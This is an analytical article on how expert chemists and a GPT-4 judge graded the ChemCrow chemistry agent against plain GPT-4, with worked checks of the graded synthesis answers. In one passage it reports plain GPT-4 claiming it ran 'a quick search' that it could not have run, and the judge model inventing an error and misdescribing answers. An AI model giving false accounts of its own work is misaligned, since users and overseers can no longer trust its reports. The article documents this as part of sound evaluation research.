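# Expert chemists and language-model judges as graders of chemistry agents

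## Background: chemistry agents, chemical notation and grading by language models

A chemistry agent is a system in which a large language model works through a chemical task in steps, using specialised software. Its answers tend to be long and open-ended, such as a plan for making a compound or an explanation of why a reaction fails. Grading them properly takes a trained chemist's time, so some developers use another language model instead. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, used both chemists and a language model to grade answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 alone and from ChemCrow, an agent that combines GPT-4 with 18 chemistry tools. The chemists preferred ChemCrow's answers for accuracy and completeness, while a GPT-4 grader favoured the answers of GPT-4 alone.

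### How ChemCrow works

The comparison system, plain GPT-4, received an instruction to act as an expert chemist, followed by the task. It answered from its training alone, without web access or other software, which is a real handicap in chemistry. Bran and colleagues point out that GPT-4 could not reliably multiply 12,345 by 98,765 or convert a compound's systematic name into its structure, while a calculator does the first exactly and a free program called OPSIN does the second.

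An agent puts the same kind of model inside a program that can run such tools and return their results. ChemCrow's prompt lists the tools, describes what each one does and what input it needs, and instructs GPT-4 to write in a fixed format. GPT-4 first writes a "Thought", a short note on the state of the task and the next step. Then it writes an "Action", which is the name of a tool, and an "Action Input", which is the input for that tool. The program then stops the text generation, runs the tool and adds the output to the text under the heading "Observation". GPT-4 continues with a new Thought, and the loop repeats until GPT-4 writes a final answer.

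In one harmless example of the loop, the researchers asked ChemCrow to plan and execute the synthesis of an insect repellent, without saying which one. The log is in ur-whitelab's *ChemCrow-runs*, the research group's public collection of its experiments. It lists the following tool calls.

| Tool | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WebSearch | "common insect repellent molecule" | DEET |
| Name2SMILES | DEET | `CCN(CC)C(=O)c1cccc(C)c1` |
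| RXNPlanner | the string above | a one-step procedure, selected from 16 routes |
| ExplosiveCheck | the string above, plus the names of the two starting materials | not known to be explosive |
| RXNExecute | the string above | synthesis completed on a laboratory robot |

DEET was a sensible choice because it is the most widely used active ingredient in mosquito repellents, according to Molecule of the Month's *DEET* (2011). The procedure mixes two liquids that can be bought, 3-methylbenzoyl chloride and diethylamine, and stirs them at 25°C. Before the robot started, the program prompted a person to confirm the launch. The product matched DEET's mass. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, reports a mass-spectrometer signal at 192.14, where DEET should give 192.

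GPT-4 played a fairly small part in this run, choosing the order of the tools and passing text from one to the next. The molecule came from a web search, the structure from a lookup tool and the route from a planner built on IBM Research's reaction software. Bran and colleagues accept that a chemist with the same tools could probably have got the same result by using them one at a time.

The loop also has a weak point, because GPT-4 writes each tool's input and a tool's result is exact only for the input it receives. In the fourth row of the table, GPT-4 gave the explosives check a mix of one structure string and two ordinary names, and the tool returned a reassuring reply. In a second DEET run in ur-whitelab's logs, the same tool rejected a structure string and requested a registry number. When GPT-4 supplied the number for 3-methylbenzoyl chloride, the tool returned an error. The reassuring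 reply is therefore poor evidence about the starting materials.

Plain GPT-4 also chose DEET when given the planning task. From memory, it gave a two-step route that converts m-toluic acid into m-toluoyl chloride and then adds diethylamine. m-Toluoyl chloride and 3-methylbenzoyl chloride are two names for one compound, so the two systems use the same starting material for the final step. A reader who doesn't know this could easily think the starting materials differ and mark one of the answers down.

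### SMILES, IUPAC names and synthesis routes

Chemists have systematic notation partly to avoid this kind of confusion. An IUPAC name, which follows the rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, encodes a structure in words. The IUPAC name for the alcohol in drinks is ethanol, in which "eth" stands for two carbon atoms, "an" for the single bond between them and "ol" for an oxygen-hydrogen group. SMILES, a notation that David Weininger began in the 1980s, writes the structure as a line of text that software can read. In SMILES, ethanol is `CCO`, two carbons and an oxygen in a row. The hydrogens are left out because the reader can work them out from the number of bonds each atom normally forms, four for carbon and two for oxygen.

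In DEET's string, `CCN(CC)C(=O)c1cccc(C)c1`, parentheses hold side branches, an equals sign stands for a double bond, and lowercase letters are the atoms of an aromatic ring, here the six-carbon ring of benzene. The two 1s mark the atoms that join to close the ring. Read from the left, the string has a two-carbon chain, a nitrogen with a second two-carbon chain, a carbon with a double bond to oxygen, and then the ring, which carries one more carbon as a side branch. Suppliers list the compound under a systematic name that describes the same structure, as in Thermo Fisher Scientific's *N,N-Diethyl-3-methylbenzamide, 97%*. The 3 in that name gives the position of the extra carbon on the ring.

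A small slip in either notation can turn one compound into another. If the side branch moves one atom along the ring, the string becomes `CCN(CC)C(=O)c1ccc(C)cc1`, which has the same characters in a slightly different order, and the only change in the name is from 3 to 4.

A synthesis route is a sequence of reactions that turns available starting materials into a target compound. Planners usually work backwards from the target. They identify a reaction that could form it, then reactions that could form the ingredients of that reaction, and so on until they reach chemicals that a laboratory can buy.

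Every step in a correct route must be a feasible reaction, meaning that the listed ingredients would give the stated product under the stated conditions. Each step before the last must produce the substance that the next step consumes, and the last step must produce the target. The DEET route meets these requirements because the nitrogen of diethylamine bonds to the carbon that held the chlorine, the chlorine leaves as hydrogen chloride, and the remaining molecule is DEET.

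One impossible step ruins a synthesis route, however sound the others are. If each step in a six-step plan had an independent 90% chance of working, the whole plan would work only about 53% of the time. Bran and colleagues give an example in their preprint, where plain GPT-4 proposed a six-step route to a catalyst, but the route included needless steps and never reached the target. They also found that the IUPAC names in GPT-4's routes typically did not match the reactions around them.

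A correct synthesis route may still not be a good one. Ramos, Collison and White (2024), in *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*, describe the aim of synthesis prediction as an optimal route from cheap, readily available and non-toxic materials. Chemists can reasonably disagree about how to weigh those qualities, but they have much less room to disagree about whether a route ends at DEET.

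### Forms of model grading

A model grader, or LLM judge, is a language model prompted to assess another system's output. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe its basic forms in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*.

In single-answer grading, the grader receives a question and one answer and returns a score, from 1 to 10 in the version used by Zheng and colleagues. In pairwise comparison, it receives two answers to the same question and names the better one or declares a tie. Pairwise comparison can pick up subtle differences that separate scores would miss, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. Comparing ten systems takes 45 comparisons per question, while single-answer grading takes ten scores. Zheng and colleagues warn, however, that single scores may shift more than pairwise verdicts when the grading model changes.

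In either form, the grader can also be given a reference answer or a rubric. With a reference answer, the grader compares the response with a solution that its users accept as correct. For DEET that could be the one-step route above, although a grader that treated it as the only valid solution would wrongly fail plain GPT-4's two-step version. A rubric lists what an answer must contain, such as the correct structure for DEET, a feasible final step and a price for each starting material, and may assign points to each item. Rubrics came into wider use after the first wave of pairwise chat comparisons, and *FairJudge* (2026) lists *Prometheus* (2023) among the early examples.

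ChemCrow's grader, EvaluatorGPT, received both answers together, labelled as the work of two students. Acting as a teacher, it graded each student separately and commented on strengths and weaknesses. Its instructions, according to Bran and colleagues, were to grade only on whether the answer addressed the task and whether the overall thought process was correct. The code in ur-whitelab's notebooks passes it the task and the two answers but no reference answer, so any judgement about the chemistry had to come from GPT-4 itself.

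### Why researchers turned to GPT-4 as a grader

The alternatives in early 2023 were poor, though the choice looks strange in hindsight. Most benchmarks for language models asked closed questions with short answers that a program could check. A synthesis plan has many acceptable forms, so a program can't match it against a key, and older automatic measures that count the words an answer shares with a reference are little help with open-ended questions. Chemistry had plenty of datasets for machine learning, but Bran and colleagues found few that tested language models on chemical tasks and no standard way to evaluate them, so they had to write their own 14 tasks with the help of chemists.

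That left human graders, whom Zheng and colleagues call the gold standard for measuring human preferences but also "exceptionally slow and costly". A model grader gives a verdict on demand, with a written explanation. GPT-4 was the obvious candidate, and the ChemCrow paper adapted its teacher-and-students prompt from earlier work that had used a language model as a grader. The first ChemCrow preprint appeared in April 2023, two months before Zheng and colleagues published the study that did most to establish the method.

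### Agreement with human preferences in chat

That study tested graders on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories that include writing, roleplay, mathematics and science. Six language models answered them, from GPT-4 down to the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of these answers, and the researchers compared the votes with the verdicts of model graders. They defined agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen judges, one of each type, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

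On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. These results are the source of the common claim that strong model graders match human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people match each other. In a separate test on about 3,000 votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, agreement was 87%.

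These figures exclude ties, and Zheng and colleagues also counted it as a tie when GPT-4 changed its verdict after they swapped the order of the two answers. With ties included, agreement on MT-Bench falls to 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people, where guessing would give 33%. The 85% figure uses only 859 of 1,343 votes, so it excludes more than a third of the comparisons, presumably including many of the closest ones. Agreement ranged from about 70% for models of similar quality to close to 100% for the most unequal pairs.

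Still, GPT-4 did about as well as another person would have by either count, and for chat that is a reasonable standard. When a voter's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the voter GPT-4's reasoning. The voters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. The reasoning may have included points they had missed, or it may just have been persuasive. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

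For chat the difference may not matter much, because the aim is to measure what people like. The default grading prompt asked for a single verdict covering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, which Zheng and colleagues list as a limitation of their study. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) cites the study's result as a finding about general chat tasks, and adds that agreement with people varies with the task and with the expertise of the human raters.

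Agreement between judges doesn't show that an answer is chemically correct. Suppose an answer on DEET is clear, complete and well organised, but puts the methyl group at position 4 of the ring instead of position 3. Most chat users would not notice the error, and a model grader that also missed it would agree with them, but a robot that followed the plan would make the wrong compound.

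## The ChemCrow grading experiment

ChemCrow's developers compared it with plain GPT-4 in two rounds, which later accounts often treat as one. For the April 2023 preprint, the developers graded the answers. The October 2023 version of the preprint and the 2024 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* report a new round, in which a panel of chemists graded the answers. The developers also used EvaluatorGPT, a GPT-4 grader, in both rounds, with different results.

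| | April 2023 | October 2023 and May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders | the developers | four expert chemists |
| Human criteria | correctness, completion | correctness, reasoning, completion |
| Human result | ChemCrow ahead on both | ChemCrow ahead on correctness and completion, about level on reasoning (as the 2024 article describes it) |
| EvaluatorGPT's result | about equal | plain GPT-4 ahead |

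### The April 2023 round

The developers put ChemCrow ahead of plain GPT-4 on both correct chemistry and task completion, while EvaluatorGPT rated the two systems about equal.

The human scores in this round came from people who had built ChemCrow and wanted it to work, so these scores deserve less trust than the later ones from a panel of chemists. A review that presents the earlier scores as the panel's has mixed up the rounds.

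### The chemists' round

The tasks in the new round covered organic synthesis, molecular design, and chemical logic and knowledge. The synthesis tasks included planning how to make DEET, aspirin, the drugs safinamide and atorvastatin, and two catalysts. In other tasks, the systems had to propose a new catalyst for converting carbon dioxide, find the boiling point of a reaction's product, or explain why adding a peroxide changes the outcome of a reaction. Another task was to design a molecule similar to paracetamol, find its price, and plan a synthesis if it cost more than $200 or nobody sold it.

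Each of the four chemists scored both answers on correctness of the chemistry, quality of reasoning and task completion. They also said which answer they found more satisfying. Their evaluation sheet showed molecules as drawings, while EvaluatorGPT had only names and SMILES strings.

Bran and colleagues tried to hide which system had written each answer in two ways. They randomised the order of the answers for each task, and they added a summarising step at the end of each ChemCrow run that turned the log of thoughts and tool calls into ordinary prose, closer to the style of plain GPT-4.

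The answers in ur-whitelab's notebooks contain clear clues to which system wrote them. The rewritten ChemCrow answers still mention "the PatentCheck tool" and "the RXNPredict tool", and several of plain GPT-4's answers open with "As an expert chemist". Unless someone removed these phrases from the evaluation sheet, a chemist could have learned to tell the systems apart after a few tasks. Shuffling the answers would still have prevented one system from always benefiting from being shown first. It would have done little about a chemist's general opinion of AI tools, though there is no sign that such opinions affected the scores.

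Bran and colleagues report that the chemists preferred ChemCrow for accuracy and completion, especially on the more complex tasks, and rated the two systems' reasoning as similar. The researchers had expected similar reasoning because ChemCrow relies on GPT-4 for it. The article shows the averages only in a chart, but a file of raw evaluation data accompanies it.

EvaluatorGPT's preference for plain GPT-4 was fairly modest, at least in the notebooks for four ordinary tasks:

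| Task | ChemCrow | Plain GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Boiling point of a reaction product | 7 | 9 |
| Comparison of two palladium catalysts | 9 | 10 |
| New catalyst for carbon dioxide conversion | 7 | 9 |
| Effect of adding a peroxide | 8 | 9 |

All eight marks are 7 or higher. When a grader uses only the top of its scale, good and bad answers get similar marks, so a point or two for presentation can determine which ranks higher.

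Neither later version explains why EvaluatorGPT rated ChemCrow and plain GPT-4 about equally in April but later preferred plain GPT-4. The systems' answers had changed between the rounds, and EvaluatorGPT graded each answer only once, so the shift may not mean much. The more reliable finding is that EvaluatorGPT did not favor ChemCrow in either round.

### The easy tasks

The chemists preferred plain GPT-4 to ChemCrow on easier tasks with a clear objective. Bran and colleagues give the syntheses of DEET, paracetamol and aspirin as examples. These compounds are well known, so GPT-4 could give fuller answers almost entirely from memory. ChemCrow used the same model but was instructed to favour tools over the model's own knowledge. This was a reasonable way to show what the tools could do, but it put ChemCrow at a disadvantage on questions that GPT-4 could already answer without them.

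Chemists and EvaluatorGPT gave similar grades on the comparison of two palladium catalysts. The chemists' average was 9.5 for ChemCrow and 9.9 for plain GPT-4, while EvaluatorGPT gave them 9 and 10. The overall disagreement must come mainly from the harder tasks. Mistaken grades also matter more on those tasks, because a chemist can look up how to make aspirin but is more likely to depend on an agent for an unfamiliar compound.

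The same catalyst question shows how much a score can depend on chance. Bran and colleagues ran ChemCrow on it five times. The reaction software returned the correct products every time, but in two runs GPT-4 misread one product, `CCc1ccc(Cl)cc1`, as having a double bond outside its ring, and then explained the reaction incorrectly. The run in the notebook with EvaluatorGPT's marks was correct. If the researchers had kept one of the two incorrect runs, the chemists would presumably have given ChemCrow much less than 9.5.

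### The count of 56 ratings

The caption to the article's results chart gives 56 human ratings for each criterion, which matches four chemists grading 14 tasks, and 14 grades from EvaluatorGPT. The supplement also lists 14 tasks, but Task 11 has no scores. Bran and colleagues say they left it unscored because ChemCrow stopped after finding that nitroglycerin is explosive. Thirteen scored tasks would produce only 52 human ratings for each criterion and 13 EvaluatorGPT grades.

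The files in ur-whitelab's collection suggest an explanation. The task folder holds 14 notebooks, numbered 1 to 15 with 11 missing. The nitroglycerin run is in a separate folder for the paper's figures, and its notebook has no answer from plain GPT-4 and no grading step.

Thirteen of the 14 task notebooks correspond to the 13 scored tasks in the supplement. The remaining notebook contains a request for a compound similar to a nerve agent. Both systems refused it, and EvaluatorGPT gave ChemCrow's refusal 8 and plain GPT-4's 7. The supplement omits this task and has the nitroglycerin example in its place, titled "Similar Molecule to Nitroglycerin", although the user in that run asked only for a synthesis plan. Bran and colleagues seem to have replaced one refusal with the other when they prepared the supplement and kept part of the old title.

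If so, 14 tasks did receive grades and the figure of 56 is correct. But the notebooks contain only EvaluatorGPT's marks, so they don't show whether the chemists rated the refused request. If the chemists skipped it, the right number is 52. The averages would probably change little either way, but a refusal is awkward to grade for task completion. EvaluatorGPT listed the failure to propose a compound as a weakness of both answers, even though declining to propose one was the right thing to do.

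The four chemists also rated the same 14 pairs of answers, so the 56 ratings cover only 14 chemistry problems and are not independent tests of the two systems. If Bran and colleagues calculated the chart's 95% confidence intervals as though all 56 ratings were independent, the intervals are probably too narrow for conclusions about chemistry tasks in general.

### The graders' instructions

The chemists and EvaluatorGPT also worked from different instructions. Bran and colleagues report that EvaluatorGPT had only the two criteria already mentioned. The chemists also scored the chemistry.

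| | Chemists | EvaluatorGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct chemistry | a separate score | not a separate criterion |
| Thought process | quality of reasoning | whether it is correct overall |
| Completion | degree of task completion | whether the answer addresses the task |
| Result | three scores and a preferred answer | one grade per answer, with comments |

EvaluatorGPT seems to have graded for clarity and coverage. Its comments in the notebooks repeatedly mention a "clear thought process" and "the full given problem", and the prompt may have contained similar words.

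This mismatch is serious because a synthesis plan can be clear and address every part of the request but still depend on reactions that don't work. A grader that looks for clarity and coverage would grade such a plan highly, while the chemists could mark it down in their separate score for correctness.

The mismatch therefore explains part of the result. The chemists found ChemCrow and the other system similar in reasoning, so a grader that looked mainly at the thought process would have agreed with them by scoring the two nearly equally.

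This part of the argument depends on the 2024 article. In the October version, Bran and colleagues wrote that people preferred ChemCrow on all three measures, including reasoning. The article's results section instead describes the reasoning as similar, but its concluding section still lists reasoning among ChemCrow's advantages. If the chemists saw a real difference in reasoning, the mismatch explains less.

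Completion is harder to explain away, because both the chemists and EvaluatorGPT used it as a criterion. The chemists rated ChemCrow higher on completion. If the two systems reasoned equally well, a grade based on reasoning and completion should have slightly favoured ChemCrow, but EvaluatorGPT favoured plain GPT-4.

One possible reply is that bad reasoning can still be easy to follow. Plain GPT-4 wrote more fluently than ChemCrow, and if its answers were much clearer, that could have outweighed its lower task completion. The chemists did not score clarity, so the experiment can't rule this out.

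A more likely explanation is that the graders understood completion differently. For example, plain GPT-4 proposed a six-step route to Takemoto's catalyst that never reached the target. A chemist who follows the structures will see that the task is unfinished, but to a grader that can't follow them, the route looks complete because it has a full sequence of steps and ends with the name of the right compound. EvaluatorGPT graded this route higher than ChemCrow's workable one-step plan.

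The human graders also seem to have used "complete" in more than one sense. Bran and colleagues' summary of the chemists' comments lists "Complete responses (when possible)" as a strength of plain GPT-4, even though the same chemists gave ChemCrow higher completion scores. An answer can be complete because it covers every part of the request or because it achieves what the user wanted. Only a grader who knows the chemistry can recognise an answer that does the first but not the second.

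EvaluatorGPT also commented on whether the chemistry was correct. It deducted a mark from ChemCrow for "minor inaccuracies" in its SMILES strings, criticised ChemCrow's boiling-point answer for a product that would not form under normal conditions, and praised answers from plain GPT-4 as accurate. A separate score for correctness might have made EvaluatorGPT check more carefully, but it was already considering correctness to some extent when it preferred plain GPT-4.

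Bran and colleagues do not report a test in which GPT-4 scored the answers separately on each of the chemists' three criteria. If plain GPT-4 still led on correctness in such a test, the wording of the prompt could not be the main reason EvaluatorGPT rated it higher. On the evidence reported, the mismatch in criteria explains well why EvaluatorGPT did not put ChemCrow far ahead, but it does not explain well why EvaluatorGPT rated plain GPT-4 higher.

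### The authors' conclusion

In October 2023, Bran and colleagues called grading by a language model unusable for comparing language models wherever factual accuracy is important, a conclusion they qualified in the 2024 article. In October, they wrote that a model without the knowledge to answer a question also lacks the knowledge to grade the answers. In an appendix, they added that systems like ChemCrow still very much needed human evaluation.

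The October abstract reported that GPT-4 "cannot distinguish between clearly wrong GPT-4 completions and Chemcrow's performance". That fits the April tie, but in the main text EvaluatorGPT rated plain GPT-4 as the better model on average. The difference matters to anyone using the grader to choose between systems, because a tie gives them no help and a preference for the worse system misleads them.

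The abstract of the 2024 article no longer contains the sentence. Bran and colleagues kept the word "unusable" in the main text but added the more limited statement that, for scientific tasks that require real-world knowledge, methods like EvaluatorGPT "for now, cannot replace expert human assessment". In their conclusion, they warn only that a model's grades may be less reliable than people's.

The experiment shows that GPT-4, as used here, could not replace the chemists as a grader, but it does not establish that model grading fails wherever facts matter. It tested only one model as a grader, on 14 tasks, with no reference answers and no separate score for correct chemistry. Missing knowledge, the proposed cause, is less certain than the result. It fits both the agreement on the easy catalyst question and the mistaken grade for Takemoto's catalyst, but Bran and colleagues did not separately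 measure what GPT-4 knew about each task.

Even so, a developer who had only EvaluatorGPT's grades would have concluded in April that the chemistry tools made no difference, and in October that ChemCrow would be better without them.

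## Graded answers checked step by step

The notebooks in ur-whitelab's collection contain both systems' answers to each task, followed by EvaluatorGPT's marks and its reasons for them. Anyone who knows some chemistry can check the answers and see which errors EvaluatorGPT noticed. The table covers the 13 ordinary chemistry tasks. Its last column is a judgement about which system's structures, reactions and quantities are more correct, and a chemist could dispute some of the entries.

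| Task | ChemCrow | Plain GPT-4 | Sounder chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safinamide synthesis and cost | 6 | 8 | ChemCrow, though neither route works as written |
| New catalyst for carbon dioxide conversion | 7 | 9 | neither |
| Ethylidenecyclohexane with hydrogen bromide | 8 | 9 | ChemCrow |
| DEET synthesis and quantities | 8 | 9 | plain GPT-4 |
| Paracetamol synthesis, cost and safety | 7 | 8 | plain GPT-4 |
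| Comparison of two palladium catalysts | 9 | 10 | about equal |
| Molecule similar to paracetamol | 7 | 9 | mixed |
| Ricci's catalyst | 7 | 9 | ChemCrow |
| Formation of a tert-butyl ether | 9 | 9.5 | ChemCrow |
| Boiling point of a reaction product | 7 | 9 | plain GPT-4 |
| Atorvastatin synthesis and cost | 7 | 8 | ChemCrow |
| Aspirin synthesis and hazards | 6 | 9 | plain GPT-4 |
| Takemoto's catalyst | 7 | 9 | ChemCrow |

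Plain GPT-4 has the higher mark in every row, by 1.6 points on average.

The April preprint includes a version of EvaluatorGPT's instructions. Bran and colleagues told it to consider "the quality and clarity of the thought process" and whether the solution addressed the full problem, and to explain why each grade was not perfect. That last instruction pushes the model to find a fault in every answer, even a correct one. The comments in the later notebooks follow the same pattern, so the later prompt was probably similar.

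In the notebooks on safinamide, paracetamol and the two palladium catalysts, EvaluatorGPT may have graded an earlier plain GPT-4 answer that the notebook no longer contains. Notebook software numbers each block of code when it runs, and in these three notebooks plain GPT-4's answer has a higher number than the grading step, so GPT-4 must have written the printed answer after the grading. The two versions were probably similar, because the researchers ran GPT-4 at a setting that keeps its output fairly constant, and EvaluatorGPT's comments in the paracetamol notebook mention the permits that the printed answer discusses. ChemCrow's answers came before the grading in all three notebooks, so the problem affects only the comments on plain GPT-4.

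### Hydrogen bromide with and without a peroxide

One task was to name the product of ethylidenecyclohexane and hydrogen bromide, then the product of the same reaction with a peroxide added. The correct answers are textbook chemistry. The notebook's cells ran in the right order.

Ethylidenecyclohexane has a ring of six carbons, one of which forms a double bond to a carbon outside the ring. Hydrogen bromide adds across this double bond, with the hydrogen going to one carbon and the bromine to the other. The product depends on which carbon gets the bromine.

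Without a peroxide, the hydrogen goes to the carbon outside the ring, which already has more hydrogens, and the bromine goes to the ring carbon. A peroxide starts a chain reaction in which a bromine atom adds first, to the less crowded carbon outside the ring.

| Reaction | Correct position of bromine | ChemCrow's product | Plain GPT-4's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bromide alone | the ring carbon | `CCC1(Br)CCCCC1` | 1-bromoethylcyclohexane |
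| With a peroxide | the carbon next to the ring | `CC(Br)C1CCCCC1` | 2-bromoethylcyclohexane |

Both of ChemCrow's strings are right. In the upper one, the bromine is attached to the atom labelled `C1`, where the ring begins, and in the lower one, the bromine is written before the ring.

Plain GPT-4 described the bromine's position correctly both times but gave names that don't match its descriptions. The correct name for the product without a peroxide is 1-bromo-1-ethylcyclohexane. "1-Bromoethylcyclohexane" most naturally means a cyclohexane with bromine on the first carbon of its ethyl group, which is the product formed with a peroxide. A generous marker could treat the mismatch as a slip in punctuation and numbering.

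The other name, "2-bromoethylcyclohexane", is wrong on either reading. It puts the bromine at the far end of the ethyl group or on a neighbouring ring carbon, and neither carbon was part of the double bond. Plain GPT-4 also described the peroxide as splitting into a methyl radical and a hydroperoxy radical, which would require breaking a carbon-oxygen bond. Peroxides start these reactions when the weak bond between their two oxygens breaks.

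EvaluatorGPT gave ChemCrow 8 and plain GPT-4 9. It marked ChemCrow down for a thin explanation, which is fair, since a student would learn more about the mechanism from plain GPT-4. It also criticized ChemCrow for giving SMILES strings instead of IUPAC names, and credited plain GPT-4 for its IUPAC names, which were wrong. The only weakness it found in plain GPT-4's answer was the lack of computational tools.

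### Takemoto's and Ricci's catalysts

The errors in plain GPT-4's route to Takemoto's catalyst are larger, but a reader has to follow the atoms through six steps to see them. The catalyst has a six-carbon ring in which two neighbouring carbons are each bonded to a nitrogen. One nitrogen carries two methyl groups. The other is part of a thiourea, a carbon double-bonded to sulfur and single-bonded to two nitrogens. The thiourea's far nitrogen is attached to a benzene ring with two trifluoromethyl groups. The molecule has no oxygen.

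Plain GPT-4 started from 2-(dimethylamino)cyclohexanol, which has the right ring and a nitrogen with two methyl groups, but has a hydroxyl group on the next ring carbon, where the catalyst has its other nitrogen. No step in GPT-4's answer replaces that oxygen with nitrogen, which is necessary to make the catalyst.

| Step | Plain GPT-4's proposal | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Protect the oxygen with a silicon group | The name given for the product describes a ring that contains silicon and oxygen, when the ring should still be six carbons |
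| 2 | Turn the amine into an isothiocyanate | The nitrogen has no hydrogens to lose, and the catalyst needs its two methyl groups |
| 3 | Make a phenylamine from the matching aniline, then protect it | "Phenylamine" and "aniline" are names for the same compound |
| 4 | Turn the protected amine into a thiourea with carbon disulfide | A thiourea needs two nitrogens, and the ingredients supply one |
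| 5 | Join the products of steps 2 and 4 | The result would have two carbon-sulfur groups, and the catalyst has one |
| 6 | Remove the protecting groups | The oxygen from the starting material is still there |

Any one of steps 2, 4 and 5 would make the plan fail. The oxygen is the quickest problem to check, because a reader only has to look at the starting material and the target, then search for a step that removes the oxygen. Bran and colleagues add that the route could scramble the three-dimensional arrangement of the starting material, and that several of the names were too inaccurate for software to read.

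ChemCrow's route mixes a diamine that already has both nitrogens on the ring with an isothiocyanate that already carries the substituted benzene ring. The free amine bonds to the carbon of the isothiocyanate, and a hydrogen moves from the amine's nitrogen to the isothiocyanate's, which forms the thiourea. Every atom in the two ingredients ends up in the catalyst. A laboratory robot later made the catalyst by this route.

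EvaluatorGPT gave ChemCrow's route a score of 7 and plain GPT-4's a 9. It praised the use of protecting groups in GPT-4's longer answer and wrote that the answer "demonstrates a deep understanding of organic synthesis". It objected that ChemCrow's answer ignored the stereochemistry of the starting material and gave no information about purification.

The criticism about stereochemistry is partly valid. ChemCrow called for the "trans" diamine, in which the two nitrogens are on opposite faces of the ring, but that compound exists in two mirror-image forms and the catalyst needs a particular one. A chemist would have to notice this and order the right form. Still, this is a smaller error than plain GPT-4's, whose plan cannot make the compound at all. The criticism about purification is weaker, because ChemCrow listed it as a step, though without a method, and EvaluatorGPT found the same gap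 in plain GPT-4's answer.

Ricci's catalyst also contains a thiourea and received the same pair of marks. ChemCrow again proposed one step, from an amino alcohol and the same isothiocyanate. Plain GPT-4 also used these two components, but it protected the alcohol, made the isothiocyanate, joined the two parts, and then removed the protecting group. That route is longer than necessary, but it should work.

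EvaluatorGPT faulted ChemCrow for omitting protecting groups and stereochemical control, which it called crucial to success. Both objections are wrong. Protecting groups are unnecessary because the amine reacts with the isothiocyanate much more readily than the alcohol does, and the robot also made this catalyst without them. The stereochemistry needs no further control because ChemCrow specified the starting material in the correct mirror-image form, and the reaction does not affect the carbons that determine that form.

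Plain GPT-4 received a 9 both for a route that reaches its target by a detour and for one that can never reach it. ChemCrow received a 7 both times for a workable plan. These marks seem not to have depended on whether the route would work.

### Correct and incorrect structure strings

The task on two palladium catalysts began with a compound that has a carbon-carbon triple bond at the end of a short chain. With Lindlar's catalyst, which is palladium made less active by lead, the reaction with hydrogen stops at a double bond, while with ordinary palladium it continues to a single bond. Both systems described these products correctly, except that they called the double-bonded product a cis alkene, one with two groups on the same side of the double bond.

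This product has no cis form, because the carbon at the end of the chain holds two hydrogens and exchanging them gives the same molecule. ChemCrow's log shows that its mistake came from a web search, which returned the general statement that Lindlar's catalyst produces cis alkenes. This is true for triple bonds in the middle of a chain, but GPT-4 applied it to one at the end.

EvaluatorGPT did not mention this error. It gave plain GPT-4 a 10 and listed no weaknesses, although the printed answer may not be the one it graded. It gave ChemCrow a 9, citing inaccuracies in the SMILES strings, but the strings, `C=Cc1ccc(Cl)cc1` and `CCc1ccc(Cl)cc1`, are correct. SMILES uses slashes to mark cis and trans forms, so EvaluatorGPT may have marked the strings down for lacking the slashes a cis product would need, but its comment is too vague to tell. The cis mistake is small, and the chemists gave both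 answers very high scores.

In another task, plain GPT-4 wrote incorrect strings, but the errors barely lowered its grade. The question was whether 2-bromo-2-methylpropane would react cleanly with a compound with an oxygen-hydrogen group on a benzene ring. Plain GPT-4 wrote the bromide as `C(C)(C)Br`, a different compound with three carbons instead of four. It explained that the oxygen on the benzene ring would replace the bromine, but its string for the product described an ester with a different carbon skeleton, in which that oxygen had not reacted. ChemCrow's strings for both ingredients and the product were correct.

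EvaluatorGPT credited both systems with correct SMILES strings, attributed plain GPT-4's product to "slight confusion", and scored GPT-4 9.5 and ChemCrow 9. It correctly noted that ChemCrow's answer listed an aldehyde in a molecule that has none. But it missed a more basic error in the same answer, which included "O-H stretching", a vibration that chemists observe with infrared light, among the compatible functional groups.

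Both systems also predicted that the reaction would go without problems, and EvaluatorGPT accepted this as correct. A chemist would be more cautious, because this kind of bromide easily loses hydrogen bromide and forms an alkene instead of the intended ether.

### Searches, prices and quantities

A reader can detect some of EvaluatorGPT's errors without knowing chemistry, by comparing the answer with EvaluatorGPT's description of it. In the task on a molecule similar to paracetamol, ChemCrow looked up the price of its proposed molecule, reported that it was not for sale and gave a synthesis plan, as the user had asked. EvaluatorGPT then criticised ChemCrow for not checking the price.

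Plain GPT-4 had no search tool, yet it wrote that "a quick search" had found its molecule for less than $200. EvaluatorGPT accepted the claim and praised GPT-4 for checking. Plain GPT-4 also gave its new molecule the alternative name "4-acetamidophenol", which is paracetamol, the compound the user wanted to modify. But its actual structure was a simple ester that a chemist would find easier to work with than ChemCrow's strained three-membered ring. A grader could defend the final marks of 7 and 9 on those grounds, but EvaluatorGPT's stated reasons were false.

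EvaluatorGPT's comments on DEET contain an invented error. It wrote that plain GPT-4 should have given the cost of diethylamine as $7.63 instead of $7.33, but plain GPT-4 had written $7.63, and $7.33 appears nowhere in its answer. The cells in this notebook ran in order, so EvaluatorGPT probably wasn't grading a different version of the answer. The instruction to explain why each grade fell short of perfect may have contributed to the error.

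EvaluatorGPT also criticised ChemCrow for pricing only two ingredients, although its route uses only two. It credited ChemCrow with working out the quantities, but these were badly wrong. Making 100 g of DEET takes at least 81 g of 3-methylbenzoyl chloride, but ChemCrow gave 52 g. It had mixed up a quantity from the small robotic procedure with the molecular weight of DEET. Plain GPT-4 did better, giving correct basic amounts for its starting acid and diethylamine. It confused grams with moles for a third ingredient, but that error would only have led the user to buy a little too much.

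### Tasks where plain GPT-4 gave the better answer

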